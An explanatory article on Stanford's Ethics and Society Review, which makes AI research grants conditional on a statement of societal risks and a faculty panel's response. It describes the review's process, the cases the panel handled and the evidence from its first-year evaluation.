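# Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: ethics reflection as a condition of AI research funding

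## Why did Stanford create a separate review for risks to society?

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) requires researchers applying for certain grants to address their project's risks to society before they receive any money. Applicants attach a short ESR statement to the proposal, naming those risks and committing to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines responds, and the funder releases the grant once that exchange is complete. The process began in 2020 at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which still required it in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for one-year projects of up to $75,000 each, required a one-page ESR statement with every proposal and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and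 Geopolitics* requires only an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs.

The founders trace the need for the ESR to scandals over medical experiments on vulnerable people. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics and Society Review* that these scandals led many ethics reviews to look only at risks to the people in a study. Nobody had the job of asking about risks to everyone else, which the founders call a "moral gap".

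### What an institutional review board looks at

In the United States, ethics review usually means review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research for risks to the people studied. An IRB has at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution, and it can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it. IFP, a US think tank, dates federal regulation of such research to the National Research Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. The act set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (the balance of harm and benefit) and justice. The Common Rule, a regulation that several federal agencies adopted in 1991, turned those principles into requirements.

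Institutional review boards (IRBs) review research that involves human subjects. A human subject, under a definition that the National Academies trace back to 1981, is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or data through intervention or interaction. Much AI research involves no such person. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, the preprint that preceded their journal article, that Stanford's own IRB regards a project about an algorithm, rather than human behavior, as outside human subjects research. Such a project can go from idea to publication without any structured ethics review.

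Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, explained in PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022) that companies collect and own much of the data, and the regulations do not cover many of those companies. She added that the data come from social media, apps, wearable devices and health records, and that research on them is largely exempt because most are public or stripped of names. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says many research ethics guidelines also exempt public and repurposed datasets, so the problem is not limited to American law.

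Hurley's remaining reason is that the serious harm falls on people the algorithm is later used on, while those whose records help to train it run a fairly low risk, mainly of being re-identified. Hurley's example is a program that hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Its designers used past health care spending to measure medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so had spent less, which led the program to underestimate their need. Even a perfect consent form for the patients in the training data would not have prevented this.

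Some AI projects do come before an IRB, for instance because they include a user study, but the board can consider only some of their risks. Section 46.111 of the Common Rule requires it to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may yield. In counting the risks, however, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Hurley finds it lopsided that the board counts the promise of new knowledge in a project's favor but disregards the prospect that someone will use that knowledge carelessly or unscrupulously.

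David Magnus, a Stanford bioethicist and one of the ESR's founders, describes a typical case in Stanford University's *Q&A* with the founders, from December 2021. A team developing wearable robotic devices had thought hard about every risk to the people who would try them in the laboratory, and how to reduce it. The team had given no thought to the privacy problems that arise when people wear the devices in daily life, which no laboratory study would reveal. It was the right time to consider those problems because the design could still be changed.

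Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions that applicants later received, assigns harm during the study to the IRB and harm after it to the ESR. The IRB therefore covers participants' privacy and what they earn for taking part, while the ESR covers the privacy of people affected by the finished product and the technology's effects on wages and jobs.

### Is the gap real?

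On the website of Stanford's Ethics & Society Review, the founders write that the Common Rule "specifically disallows review of consequences to human society". This overstates the regulation, which excludes from review only the long-range effects of applying knowledge.

SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on human research protections, noted in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that many IRBs already routinely consider risks to people outside the study. It found nothing in the regulations that forbids this. Another passage of the Common Rule requires prompt reporting of unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and the Belmont Report mentions effects on families and on "society at large". Tuskegee also provides a precedent. From 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis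 from the men in the study.

SACHRP judges harms by what it calls causal proximity, or how directly they stem from the research. Its members imagined a study of aggression in the younger brothers of adolescents with a criminal record. The findings could stigmatize the families, and SACHRP would have an IRB weigh that harm because it comes directly from the research and careful design could lessen it. The findings could also persuade the authorities to put such families under closer surveillance, but SACHRP would not have the IRB consider that harm because it depends on other people's later decisions.

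So the gap is narrower than the founders' wording suggests. It still includes most of what worries critics of AI, because a biased lending model or a surveillance tool causes harm only after someone deploys it. SACHRP also acknowledged that studies of data without names attached can harm whole groups while escaping review altogether. It left that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, but did not make any one of them responsible for it.

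A commenter on Hurley's second PRIM&R blog post thought that IRBs needed no new powers. They must already judge the importance of the knowledge a study will produce, and the commenter argued that this importance can be negative. Many board members would hesitate to approve a study so poor that it would probably yield false results. In the commenter's view, a board should likewise subtract from a study's value if the foreseeable result is that people will lose benefits, go to prison or suffer discrimination.

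This clever reading has some support in the wording of the rule, since the exclusion covers risks and doesn't mention the value of knowledge. But people mostly lose benefits or go to prison through public policy, and effects on public policy are the regulation's own example of what to leave out. A board that followed the reader's advice would consider under one heading what it must ignore under another. The argument also helps only with projects that reach a board, and a new training method or a model built from public images may not.

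The same reader worried that if a board judged the social effects of findings, its members' politics would influence their decisions, and saw no clear basis for settling the resulting conflicts. At a PRIM&R meeting some years earlier, it had become clear that some IRB staff would regard research as harmful if it could support gun control.

Academics have long objected even to the narrower powers that IRBs already have. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) called the existing duty to judge the importance of a colleague's results an "obvious potential threat to academic freedom" and pointed out that the regulations provide for no appeal. More recently, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argued in *Science Is the Thing* that IRBs overreach within their current remit. Evan Morris, who studies brain imaging, once applied to be a subject in his own experiment so that his students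 could watch. The board's questions included how he would obtain consent from himself, and its approval came after the semester had ended. In the Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026), a group of professors endorsed the reforms that Morris and colleagues had proposed and accused IRBs of drifting into supervision of the political implications of research. Morris chaired the committee that drafted the statement, so the two documents are far from independent, but they show how hard it would be to win support for giving IRBs a wider remit.

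The ESR's founders grant that the worry about overreach is "not unreasonable", and they left the IRB as it was and gave the new questions to a different body. Bernstein and colleagues see an advantage in this, because federal rules dictate much of what an IRB does and can produce ethical window dressing, while a panel outside those rules can change its methods as it learns. The panel also has less power. An IRB can stop a study that needs its approval from collecting data, but the ESR can hold up only grants from programs that have agreed to take part. A separate panel does not fully answer the objection, since a study on gun control could divide a faculty panel as easily as an IRB.

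People have always been able to misuse research, and Hurley acknowledges that science has generally accepted this risk in the name of academic freedom. Hurley considers the problem more pressing in AI because a system that learns from past data will carry past injustice into future decisions, and is often too opaque for anyone to spot the fault. These reasons for starting with AI do not exempt other fields from the same questions, and Hurley also wondered whether all research should face a review like Stanford's.

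### From an email to a pilot

The idea came out of a failed grant application by Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean of Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, and Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist. In an email about the rejected proposal, Satz remarked that IRBs were concerned with risks to human subjects and not with risks to human society. Bernstein recalls in the Stanford University interview that the comment put into words an uncertainty he had felt for much of his career. He kept thinking about it and eventually developed a plan for a review of effects on society, tied to grant money.

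Bernstein then contacted Margaret Levi, a political scientist who directed Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. They pitched the plan to HAI's leaders, who introduced them to Magnus, a veteran of ethics review.

James Landay, a computer scientist and HAI's associate director, was easily persuaded. He explained in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that HAI had meant from the beginning to look at AI's impact on society, but could only tell researchers that it thought the matter important. A one-year pilot began in spring 2020. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Review Board (ERB) Statement*, the instructions for that year's applicants, describes the new body as provisional and gives the founders' original reason for creating it: academics and the public now routinely criticized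 AI research for its effects on society, and procedures that came from medicine did not guard against those effects.

The ESR was first called the Ethics Review Board, as the title of those instructions shows. Under that name, the founders sought support from the Public Interest Technology University Network, which funded the work through one of its challenge grants. The report on the grant, *Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Satz, Bernstein and Levi, 2021), already uses the name Ethics and Society Review. The new name is harder to confuse with an institutional review board and includes the word "society".

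Stanford had a model to work from. Bernstein and colleagues credit the Microsoft Research Ethics Review Program, begun in 2013, which they say uses the methods of anthropology to examine what research does to communities and societies as well as to individuals. According to the ESR's website, Microsoft did this by expanding the definition of "human subjects" to include such risks. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes the program more narrowly, as an internal service that helps teams protect the people who take part in academic research and supports an IRB registered with the federal government since 2017. It also offers researchers a list of questions about the possible impacts of using a dataset, but the evidence that Microsoft pioneered the review of risks to society comes mostly from Stanford's description.

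### Why the founders tied the review to money

Stanford added a link between ethics review and grants. Most AI researchers at the university never have to deal with an IRB, but nearly all of them look for funding, and Bernstein saw the application for internal money as the "one point of leverage" a university has.

The review was attractive partly because it happens early. Researchers applying for a grant have usually not settled on their data, their models, the people they will consult or how they will test the result. If a panel raises a privacy problem then, they may change the design. Some conferences ask for statements on social impact, but researchers submit these with the finished paper, when little can still be changed. Landay makes the same point about products, which come even later.

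The founders also wanted to reach researchers who would never volunteer for ethics reflection. AI researchers already had access to checklists and drop-in advice sessions, which Bernstein and colleagues consider valuable, but the people who use them are those who already care. A funding condition also applies to researchers who don't. IRBs became established at American universities in the same way, as a requirement for receiving public money. The ESR has a much narrower scope because it covers only the funding programs that have joined. A Stanford professor who can fund the same project from another source never has to write an ESR statement.

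## How does a proposal pass through the review, and who has the last word?

Applicants submit the ESR statement together with the research proposal, and HAI first judges the proposal on its scientific merit. Only the proposals that HAI would already like to fund go on to the ESR panel, which saves the panel from reading proposals that would fail anyway.

For this to work, Bernstein and colleagues explain, HAI had to give an outside group some influence over its grants and let that group contact applicants before they had official news of their award. It also had to estimate how many proposals would arrive, so that the founders could recruit enough panelists, and to allow more time. Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2020) lists a deadline of August 21 and notification of winners by late September, which left about five weeks for both reviews.

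### What the panel does

At least two panelists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a complementary field. Each gives it a score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and comments on what harm the project could do, whether the researchers found principles or strategies to prevent it, and whether they built these into the design of the research. New panelists can study past proposals and the panel's responses, and the chairs hold open video calls for anyone who wants to talk.

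The chairs pick the projects with the highest scores for a panel meeting. The assigned panelists describe each project and their reactions, and the others make suggestions. By the end, the chairs and panelists decide which projects to recommend immediately and which researchers must first respond to the comments.

As Bernstein and colleagues describe it, every research team receives the written comments, but not the score or the panelists' names. Teams whose projects caused little concern learn that the ESR will recommend funding, and need not reply. The others enter what the founders call iteration, in which they reply in writing, the panelists read the reply, and a chair drafts an answer. The chairs handle all contact from this point, so that panelists don't damage their relations with colleagues. If the two sides aren't nearing agreement by email, they meet. The exchange takes one to two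 weeks, according to the ESR's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers' replies, with any new commitments, become addenda to the original statement. The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

Keeping the score private can leave researchers unsure how serious the board considers each problem. One engineer told the evaluators that the comments gave no real sense of this. A medical researcher had the same complaint and said that judging the importance of a concern was the hard part.

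### How the statement changed

The form for the first seed grants, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* (2020), had two parts. In the first, applicants described the risks their research posed to the society it was aimed at, to vulnerable groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and translated the principles into their own design decisions. They also had to explain how they would get any expertise the team lacked. The form's example was a healthcare algorithm that might be biased against Black people. An applicant could propose that researchers audit all such algorithms for risks to under-represented groups, and then explain how the team would collect the data for its own audit.

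The founders added the second part because, as Bernstein and colleagues found, early applicants would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which made a project sound safer but did not change it. Fourteen of the 35 seed grant statements in the first year mistakenly covered matters for an IRB, such as how to stop a robotic device from hurting people in a laboratory study. Panelists sometimes made the same mistake and asked for more about consent or data privacy when applicants had rightly left these out.

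Researchers wanted more guidance too. One engineer said that the prompt amounted to "what do you think is wrong?" and that it was very difficult to find flaws in your own story. The founders hesitated to make the form too rigid, and one social scientist who wanted more help also worried that the statements would become "template-y". The founders had also noticed that many of the people asking for more material had not spent time on what they already had.

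The later template from Stanford University has applicants go through three steps for each risk. They describe what could happen once a company sells the technology or a government turns the findings into policy. They state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce the risk. Then they commit to something specific in their own research design. The instructions also tell them to leave out anything that belongs to the IRB, and include a table of common risks, which the ESR's team compiled from earlier proposals. In shortened form:

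| Risk | Example | Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Data for a wellbeing sensor include too few low-income people | Train and test with the communities the algorithm will probably affect | Recruit low-income participants |
| Diverse design and deployment | A school choice algorithm ignores families whom past systems disadvantaged | Consult the people affected | Add a researcher with the relevant expertise, or involve those families in the design |
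| Dual use | Governments or employers use a sensor for surveillance | Give control to the people the sensor monitors | Keep all data on the user's device, and argue for this design in papers and talks |
| Harms to subgroups | Teachers lose their jobs to better education software | Amplify teachers' abilities instead of replacing them | Make the software depend on teachers' input and oversight |

In the 2026 seed grant round, the ESR statement fills the last of the proposal's three pages. Stanford HAI expects to make about 25 awards, and lists the ESR's recommendations last among its seven selection criteria. Using them as a criterion doesn't quite match the original design, in which HAI chose the projects it wanted before the panel saw them. HAI doesn't explain in the call how it weighs the recommendations against criteria such as novelty.

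The ESR is harder to find in the rules for the much larger Hoffman-Yee grants, worth up to $500,000 in the first year and up to $2 million more over the next two. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* (2026), the call for letters of intent, requires applicants to answer the question "What are the risks and payoffs?" It does not mention the ESR there or in the selection criteria, which apply to both the letters and the full proposals. HAI sets out the other requirements for full proposals separately, so it may still require the review for these grants. Seven teams won a total of $3.5 million in the 2026 round, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*.

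### The AI tutoring proposal

In the first year, six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology submitted one of the large proposals. They wanted to build new AI tutors and test them online and in ordinary schools. Bernstein and colleagues describe the panel's three questions and the researchers' answers.

The panel first asked whether schools would use the research to justify replacing teachers. The researchers had written that their tools would help teachers do more, and would teach alone only where no human was available. The panelists asked what would make the system better at helping a teacher than at replacing one. In reply, the researchers cited work that placed teachers among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI. They also committed to designing the systems on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student.

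The panel then asked whether the data would include students from diverse backgrounds, and how the team would recruit them. The researchers chose a team member who specialized in inclusive education for marginalized communities to lead this work. They also promised to test whether the system still worked with different groups of students.

The last question was about what the system would learn to do. If the researchers reward it for keeping students engaged over the long term, the easiest way to earn more reward may be to concentrate on students who would probably have stayed anyway. Students at high risk of dropping out, who tend to come from poorer families, would then get less help, although nobody intended this. The researchers answered that solving this problem was an explicit goal of the project, and committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout.

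The panel accepted all three answers, but some are stronger than others. The citation about teachers' jobs is the kind of reassurance the founders were trying to discourage, and that answer would have been poor without the design constraint. Anyone can check whether a tutoring system needs a teacher in the room, although a company that later copies the system could remove that requirement. The promise to consult experts leaves the retention problem unsolved. That is reasonable for research that has not started, but someone would have to ask later what the experts had advised.

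### Can the panel say no?

The panel can delay a grant and recommend against it, but HAI makes the final decision. Under the 2020 form, a case goes to HAI's executive leadership if the researchers and the panel cannot agree, and the later template keeps this rule. Bernstein and colleagues write that HAI wanted to keep the final decision, and that they regard a recommendation against funding as a last resort. In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, Stanford HAI (2024) wrote that if no feasible mitigation is enough for the level of risk, the ESR explains to the researchers why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder.

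The founders want the panelists to act as coaches. Panelists found this difficult because academics are used to reviewing each other's work. They disagreed about how aggressively to raise problems, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. They also debated when poor methods count as an ethical problem, since a badly designed sociology study can mislead policymakers.

A panel that cannot reject proposals may end up approving all of them after some correspondence. The founders recognize this risk, which they call ethics-washing, or review for show. Critics could find some support in the founders' account of a seed grant for sensing stress at work.

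Faculty in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure workers' stress noninvasively. They acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but offered no principle or design feature to prevent it, saying only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked for specific features, and one panelist pointed them to earlier work on giving participants their own results. The researchers met one of the chairs and then wrote about how they would protect their data, but still didn't address what would happen once the technology left the laboratory. They finally promised to explain the privacy protections in their design, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel decided that this promise and the conversations were appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended funding.

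Day, in *ESR*, summarized a September 2021 discussion of the preprint at the Data Ethics Club, whose participants included data scientists and a machine learning engineer. The participants thought that the stress researchers had not really responded to the concerns, and that the board had made little use of its power to say no. The first complaint is a little harsh, but the promise was weak, because an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore a paragraph in an academic paper. The founders hoped that researchers at a prominent university could influence how others in the field build such systems, which is possible but slow. In the later template, the founders kept the promise as an example of mitigation for dual use, but added a technical example, running the algorithm on the user's device and keeping the data there, which would give an employer much less to collect.

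Another seed grant looks worse on this point. Its researchers planned to build remote sensing models, which analyze observations of the Earth made from a distance, for sustainability. They argued that the work added little to the danger of mass surveillance because authoritarian states could already collect the data they needed, and they committed to working only on sustainability. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the panelists noticed that this argument assumed malicious actors would prefer other datasets, and that identifying a risk does not prevent it. The panel still cleared the project without requiring a reply.

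The panel's advice can also achieve more than its formal powers suggest. Stanford HAI describes a team that proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. Using the examples in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realized someone could use the tool to develop poisons. They offered to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, so they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the ESR voluntarily, and this led the ESR's team to start work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The case suggests that the review is not purely for show, although the account comes from the ESR's own team.

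To see whether researchers kept their promises, the founders planned to check on each project through its annual report to HAI. Stanford HAI's 2026 seed grant terms require a final report covering findings, impact, future plans and a list of publications and talks, but they do not list the commitments in the ESR statement among the report's contents.

### The fear of gatekeeping

Other critics worry that the panel could become too powerful. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed researchers on whether the ESR should have the power to reject proposals. Of the 26 who answered, 11 strongly agreed, seven agreed, two somewhat agreed, five were neutral and one somewhat disagreed. None of them had lost a grant because of the ESR, since HAI had already wanted to fund them all and the panel eventually supported every project. That may explain why there was more support than one might expect from people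 whose money was at stake.

The interviewees were more cautious. Eleven would let the panel reject an especially problematic proposal, but five of them strongly urged the panel to put discussion first. These five wanted every applicant to have a chance to revise, and would allow rejection only if the researchers still refused to engage and that refusal was documented.

Most of the resistance came from engineers. One feared that HAI would start to rank proposals on a weighted score of scientific merit and benefit to society. HAI's 2026 criteria go some way toward this, since they list intellectual merit, positive impact and the ESR's recommendations together, though without weights. Another engineer argued that troubling research will happen anyway, and that concern about its outcome is a reason to study it. A third would stop a project shown to be harming people, but not because of what it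 might do. Since the ESR reviews projects before they begin, it could stop almost none of them under that standard.

A medical researcher raised a better objection, which was that an IRB gets into serious trouble if it approves too many harmful studies, but nothing comparable would happen to the ESR, so it isn't clear how much authority it should have. The founders accept that the panel will miss things, and suggest that it might then publish a short statement acknowledging the problem and reflect on how to do better. That seems adequate for an adviser, but a panel with a real veto would need to be more accountable for its mistakes, including stopping good projects.

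Some researchers saw the panel as a threat, but one earth scientist called a body of experts with the power to decide "a safeguard", because investigators are often unqualified to weigh harms against benefits themselves. The panel has also backed down when researchers knew more. It asked one team how it would share findings about sea levels with nearby indigenous communities. The team replied that sea level did not change more for communities near an ice sheet than for others, and the panelists dropped the question. The researcher was glad to deal with people who listened rather than a form to fill in.

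### Who decides, and who can see the decisions

Bernstein and colleagues say the panel that decides what is ethical should be a cross-section of respected and relevant faculty, so that researchers frustrated by a decision can still trust the people who made it. For 2021–22, Stanford University listed seven faculty panelists, from fields including sociology, history and computer science, and two staff panelists. All of them worked at Stanford. Their standing may reassure a colleague whose grant is on hold, but such a panel gives teachers and office workers no say in research that could change their jobs.

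The panel has no community stakeholders, which the founders call an obvious limitation and a starting point for their next steps. This was also the first criticism on the Data Ethics Club's list. The panel holds applicants to a higher standard than it meets itself, since its template recommends consulting the people a project will affect. In a 2024 letter to the NSF, the ESR's team reports that the exclusion of such people came up as a risk in 26% of HAI projects, but still describes the panel as experts from various disciplines. Adding outsiders would be difficult because each project affects different people and the panel has only a week or two. Day also notes that it is hard to identify people who are affected by a product they never use, such as those without a Facebook account who are affected by its influence on politics.

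Outsiders cannot easily check the panel's standards either. Stanford keeps the example proposals and statements in a folder that only people with a Stanford account can open, because the researchers agreed to share them within the university but did not want them to be public. The founders have published anonymized cases and counts of common risks, which help other universities copy the process, but a reader cannot compare a full statement with the panel's response to it. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the ESR should publish clear principles and guidelines for its discussions, but they had not yet settled how much mitigation is enough.

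## Did the review change the research?

The panel eventually backed all 41 proposals that HAI sent it in the first year, so any effect the review had was on what the researchers did, not on who got money. All six of the large Hoffman-Yee proposals and ten of the 35 seed grant proposals went through iteration, for a total of 16 (39%). Three of the seed grant teams had to reply more than once.

To find out what difference this made, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants. They heard back from 23 projects, but the results add up to 26 answers, presumably because some projects sent more than one. They did not survey the large teams, although the panel had questioned every one of them. Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers also spoke for 30 to 60 minutes each with 16 researchers from 15 of the seed projects. Seven of those projects were in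 engineering, and five of the 15 had gone through iteration. Bernstein and colleagues also classified the risks in all 35 statements and in the panel's comments on them.

### What the researchers reported

All 26 respondents were willing to submit future proposals to the ESR. For this small sample, Bernstein and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 100%. But about eight of the 26 would submit only if they had to, which is weak evidence of support, since anyone who wants the grant has to submit anyway. Everyone who had gone through iteration would submit voluntarily, even though the panel had delayed their grants.

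The founders' most quoted result is that 58% of respondents (15 of 26, with an interval of 37% to 77%) felt the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Six of the others disagreed and five were neutral. Five of the 15 only "somewhat" agreed, and if they are not counted as agreeing, the share falls to ten of 26, or 38%. Another 12 projects never replied. If one person from each had answered no, the share would be 39%, and if they had all answered yes, it would be 71%.

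Of the six people who went through iteration with the panel, four (67%) felt that the ESR had influenced their design, and one of the other two strongly disagreed. Of the 20 who did not have to reply to the panel, 11 (55%) agreed. These groups are too small to show that more contact with the panel has more effect. If one of the four had answered differently, the share among those who went through iteration would have been 50%, lower than in the other group.

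In the December 2021 interview *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, Bernstein said he had expected researchers to complain about red tape and was very pleasantly surprised that such a light process had benefited the design of half the projects. His claim of a benefit goes further than the survey, in which researchers rated whether the ESR had influenced their design and could have agreed without thinking the design was any better.

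Four of the 16 interviewees named a concrete change they had made. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had changed the project's approach to privacy and dual use. The other two described larger changes. The founders count one of them, an engineer, as having changed the project's main research question, but the engineer was more tentative: "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy".

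Six others had no changes to report yet because their research had barely started, but they expected some. Five thought that the ESR had changed nothing. The last interviewee believed that the panel's comments could have made a difference, but the comments concerned data that the team had collected before applying for the grant.

More of the interviewees said the process had changed their thinking. Eight said it raised issues they had not considered, and six said it made them think harder about issues they already knew. A psychologist was unaware of some ethical implications of the AI part of the project until the statement prompted a conversation with the co-leader. An engineer's team set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology because it would be embarrassing if the panel found obvious ones first. People who never had to answer the panel may still have felt some influence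 because they had done much of the work before the panel read their statements.

The researchers' engagement with ethics left plenty of room for improvement. Only two interviewees had experienced any structured ethics review outside the ESR and the IRB, one through a requirement of the machine learning conference NeurIPS and one through a campus ethics center. Ten said they engaged with research ethics often or increasingly, but when the interviewers asked what this involved, only three people, none of them engineers, mentioned anything beyond what an IRB covers.

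### The building that senses its occupants

The founders do not name the four interviewees who changed their projects. But one researcher from the pilot, civil engineering professor Sarah Billington, has spoken publicly, in an account Stanford HAI published in June 2021. She proposed buildings that use sensors and machine learning to detect how their occupants are doing and respond, for instance by adjusting the building's systems.

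The panel worried that someone could use the platform to monitor employees or to pursue only productivity. It also pointed out that a later employer in the building could misuse the sensors, which Billington said the team had not thought through. After discussions with the panel to clarify the project's purpose and privacy safeguards, the researchers began to consider new ways to aggregate the data and remove identities from it. They also expanded the research to study how people do and don't want others to use information about them, and how comfortable they are sharing it.

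The panel also suggested that the researchers advocate for ethics in their field, which had not occurred to Billington. In the next talk on the project, Billington stressed the need for privacy-preserving research.

This case is a good example of what the founders hoped for, because it involved a new line of research and not only a promise. But privacy was already a major part of the team's plans, and Billington credits the ESR with having "deepened the conversations" the team was already having. Some of the changes were also still under consideration when Stanford HAI, which had paid for both the project and the pilot, published the story.

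### What the panel noticed

The founders have better evidence on what the panel contributed, because they could use documents instead of opinions. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. One author sorted the risks into 14 themes, and a second repeated part of the work as a check. Their agreement averaged 0.96, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

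| Theme | Statements that raised it | Projects on which the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Diverse design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to subgroups | 7 | 11 |
| Errors by the tool or its user | 2 | 4 |

Researchers most often raised the question of who was missing from their data, while panelists most often added the risk of harm to particular groups, such as poorer people who cannot afford the technology an AI system needs. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the panel's count includes only risks absent from the statement. The more often researchers raised a theme themselves, the less often the panel could add it. The coders also took statements literally. When one team wrote that a facial recognition system might make mistakes, the coders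 counted a tool error. They would have counted harm to subgroups only if the team had added that the system might misidentify some groups more often.

Even so, the pattern is informative. An engineer can see from a spreadsheet that a dataset has too few low-income students, but foreseeing how a working product will affect those students takes knowledge of the world outside the laboratory, which an anthropologist or a historian can bring to a panel.

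It is less clear what the researchers did with the panel's additions. On 18 of the 26 projects where panelists raised a new risk, the panel recommended funding without requiring a reply. Those risks may have been minor, and the founders did not record whether the researchers acted on the comments they received. Panelists also raised problems much more often than they suggested solutions. They offered specific ways of reducing a risk only six times, pointed to relevant earlier work four times and suggested a possible collaborator twice.

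### Complaints

The most common complaint was that the form was too vague, and several interviewees asked for examples, a workshop or a training module. Nobody wanted a shorter statement, and one person feared that a tighter limit would mean more work because it is hard to fit these issues into less than a page. But nearly all interviewees said they would not have time for a more demanding process.

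Opinions of the panel's comments varied more. Bernstein and colleagues report that four interviewees found the comments the most helpful part of the process, while three others chose revising their statement in response. The medical researcher who wanted help judging how important a concern was also wanted help with the next step, deciding whether a project's benefits outweigh its harms. The panel had not provided that help. An engineer compared the comments to a paper review, full of details missing from the statement, and would have preferred to hear what such a distinguished committee thought of the whole project.

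Another engineer had to reply to the panel more than once, and by the last round it felt "a little bit like busy work". The engineer thought the questions would not change the research, and the panel seemed to want an answer on file. The engineer also could not see how the ESR differed from an IRB, and regretted that the process made ethics feel like a chore. This was the one such complaint in 16 interviews, but only five of the 15 projects had gone through iteration. The founders suggested that a short meeting might work better than written replies, though it would take more of the panel's time.

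### What the evaluation could not establish

The founders acknowledge several weaknesses. They call all their analyses exploratory, meaning that they did not state their hypotheses in advance. They spoke to researchers only after the review, so they do not know how the same people thought about ethics before it. An effect might have faded by the time of the interviews, or the researchers' attitudes might have had other causes. A few participants had chosen the grant program because it included the ESR, and they would probably have thought about ethics anyway.

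About four in five respondents said they had discussed ethics in the month before the survey. The founders present this as evidence of conversations before the ESR, but the survey came after the review, so some of those conversations may have been about the ESR.

The founders also had no comparison group. They could have looked at Stanford researchers who applied for similar grants without an ESR requirement and asked how many had changed their designs between application and award. Some would have, since researchers often revise their plans. Without such a group, the results can't show how many of the 15 who felt influenced would have made much the same changes on their own.

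The team that designed and ran the ESR also evaluated it. As a precaution, the founders brought in interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty, and Satz, who as a dean supervised some of the researchers and panelists, did not analyze the data. The interviewers promised not to name anyone, but they told each researcher that a report would go to HAI's executive committee, so a researcher who hoped for another HAI grant still had a reason to hold back criticism.

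Most importantly, the evaluation covered only what researchers said and planned. It would be very hard to measure whether the ESR reduced harm, because the harm might come years later and from a company that had merely read the research. It would be much easier to check whether researchers kept their commitments. For example, the remote sensing team promised to test its models around the world, particularly in Africa, and anyone could look for those tests in its publications. The founders planned to check on projects through annual grant reports but do not appear to have published any results, and their first-year study still seems to be the only published evaluation of the ESR.

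### The record since the first year

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) letter to the National Science Foundation. The ESR's team still classifies the risks in every proposal and in the panel's comments. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening of existing inequities in 60%, erosion of privacy in 45%, errors by the AI tool in 34% and mistakes by its users in 23%.

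One of these projects was an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers. The researchers and panelists considered that insurers might use it to deny claims. They also discussed existing racial and economic disparities in cancer treatment, which a model could learn from the data and make worse.

These percentages measure how often someone wrote a risk down. A project counts toward the 80% whether its researchers removed the bias, reduced it or only mentioned it. It also isn't safe to compare the percentages with the first year, when ten of 35 statements raised dual use, because the team has changed its categories and AI itself has changed. Applicants also now receive a list of common risks that includes dual use, and people tend to find the risks they see on such a list. The letter credits the ESR with fostering an "ethical mindset" that carries over into researchers' later work, but includes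 no data on this.

The toxicity prediction team went back to the ESR for advice because the guidance was inadequate, a point for which Stanford HAI cites Shankar and Zare (2022), *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials*. The danger that someone would use such a tool to develop poisons was realistic. In a paper from the same year, other researchers described using an AI drug discovery system to design toxic molecules instead, and within six hours they had designs for more than 40,000.

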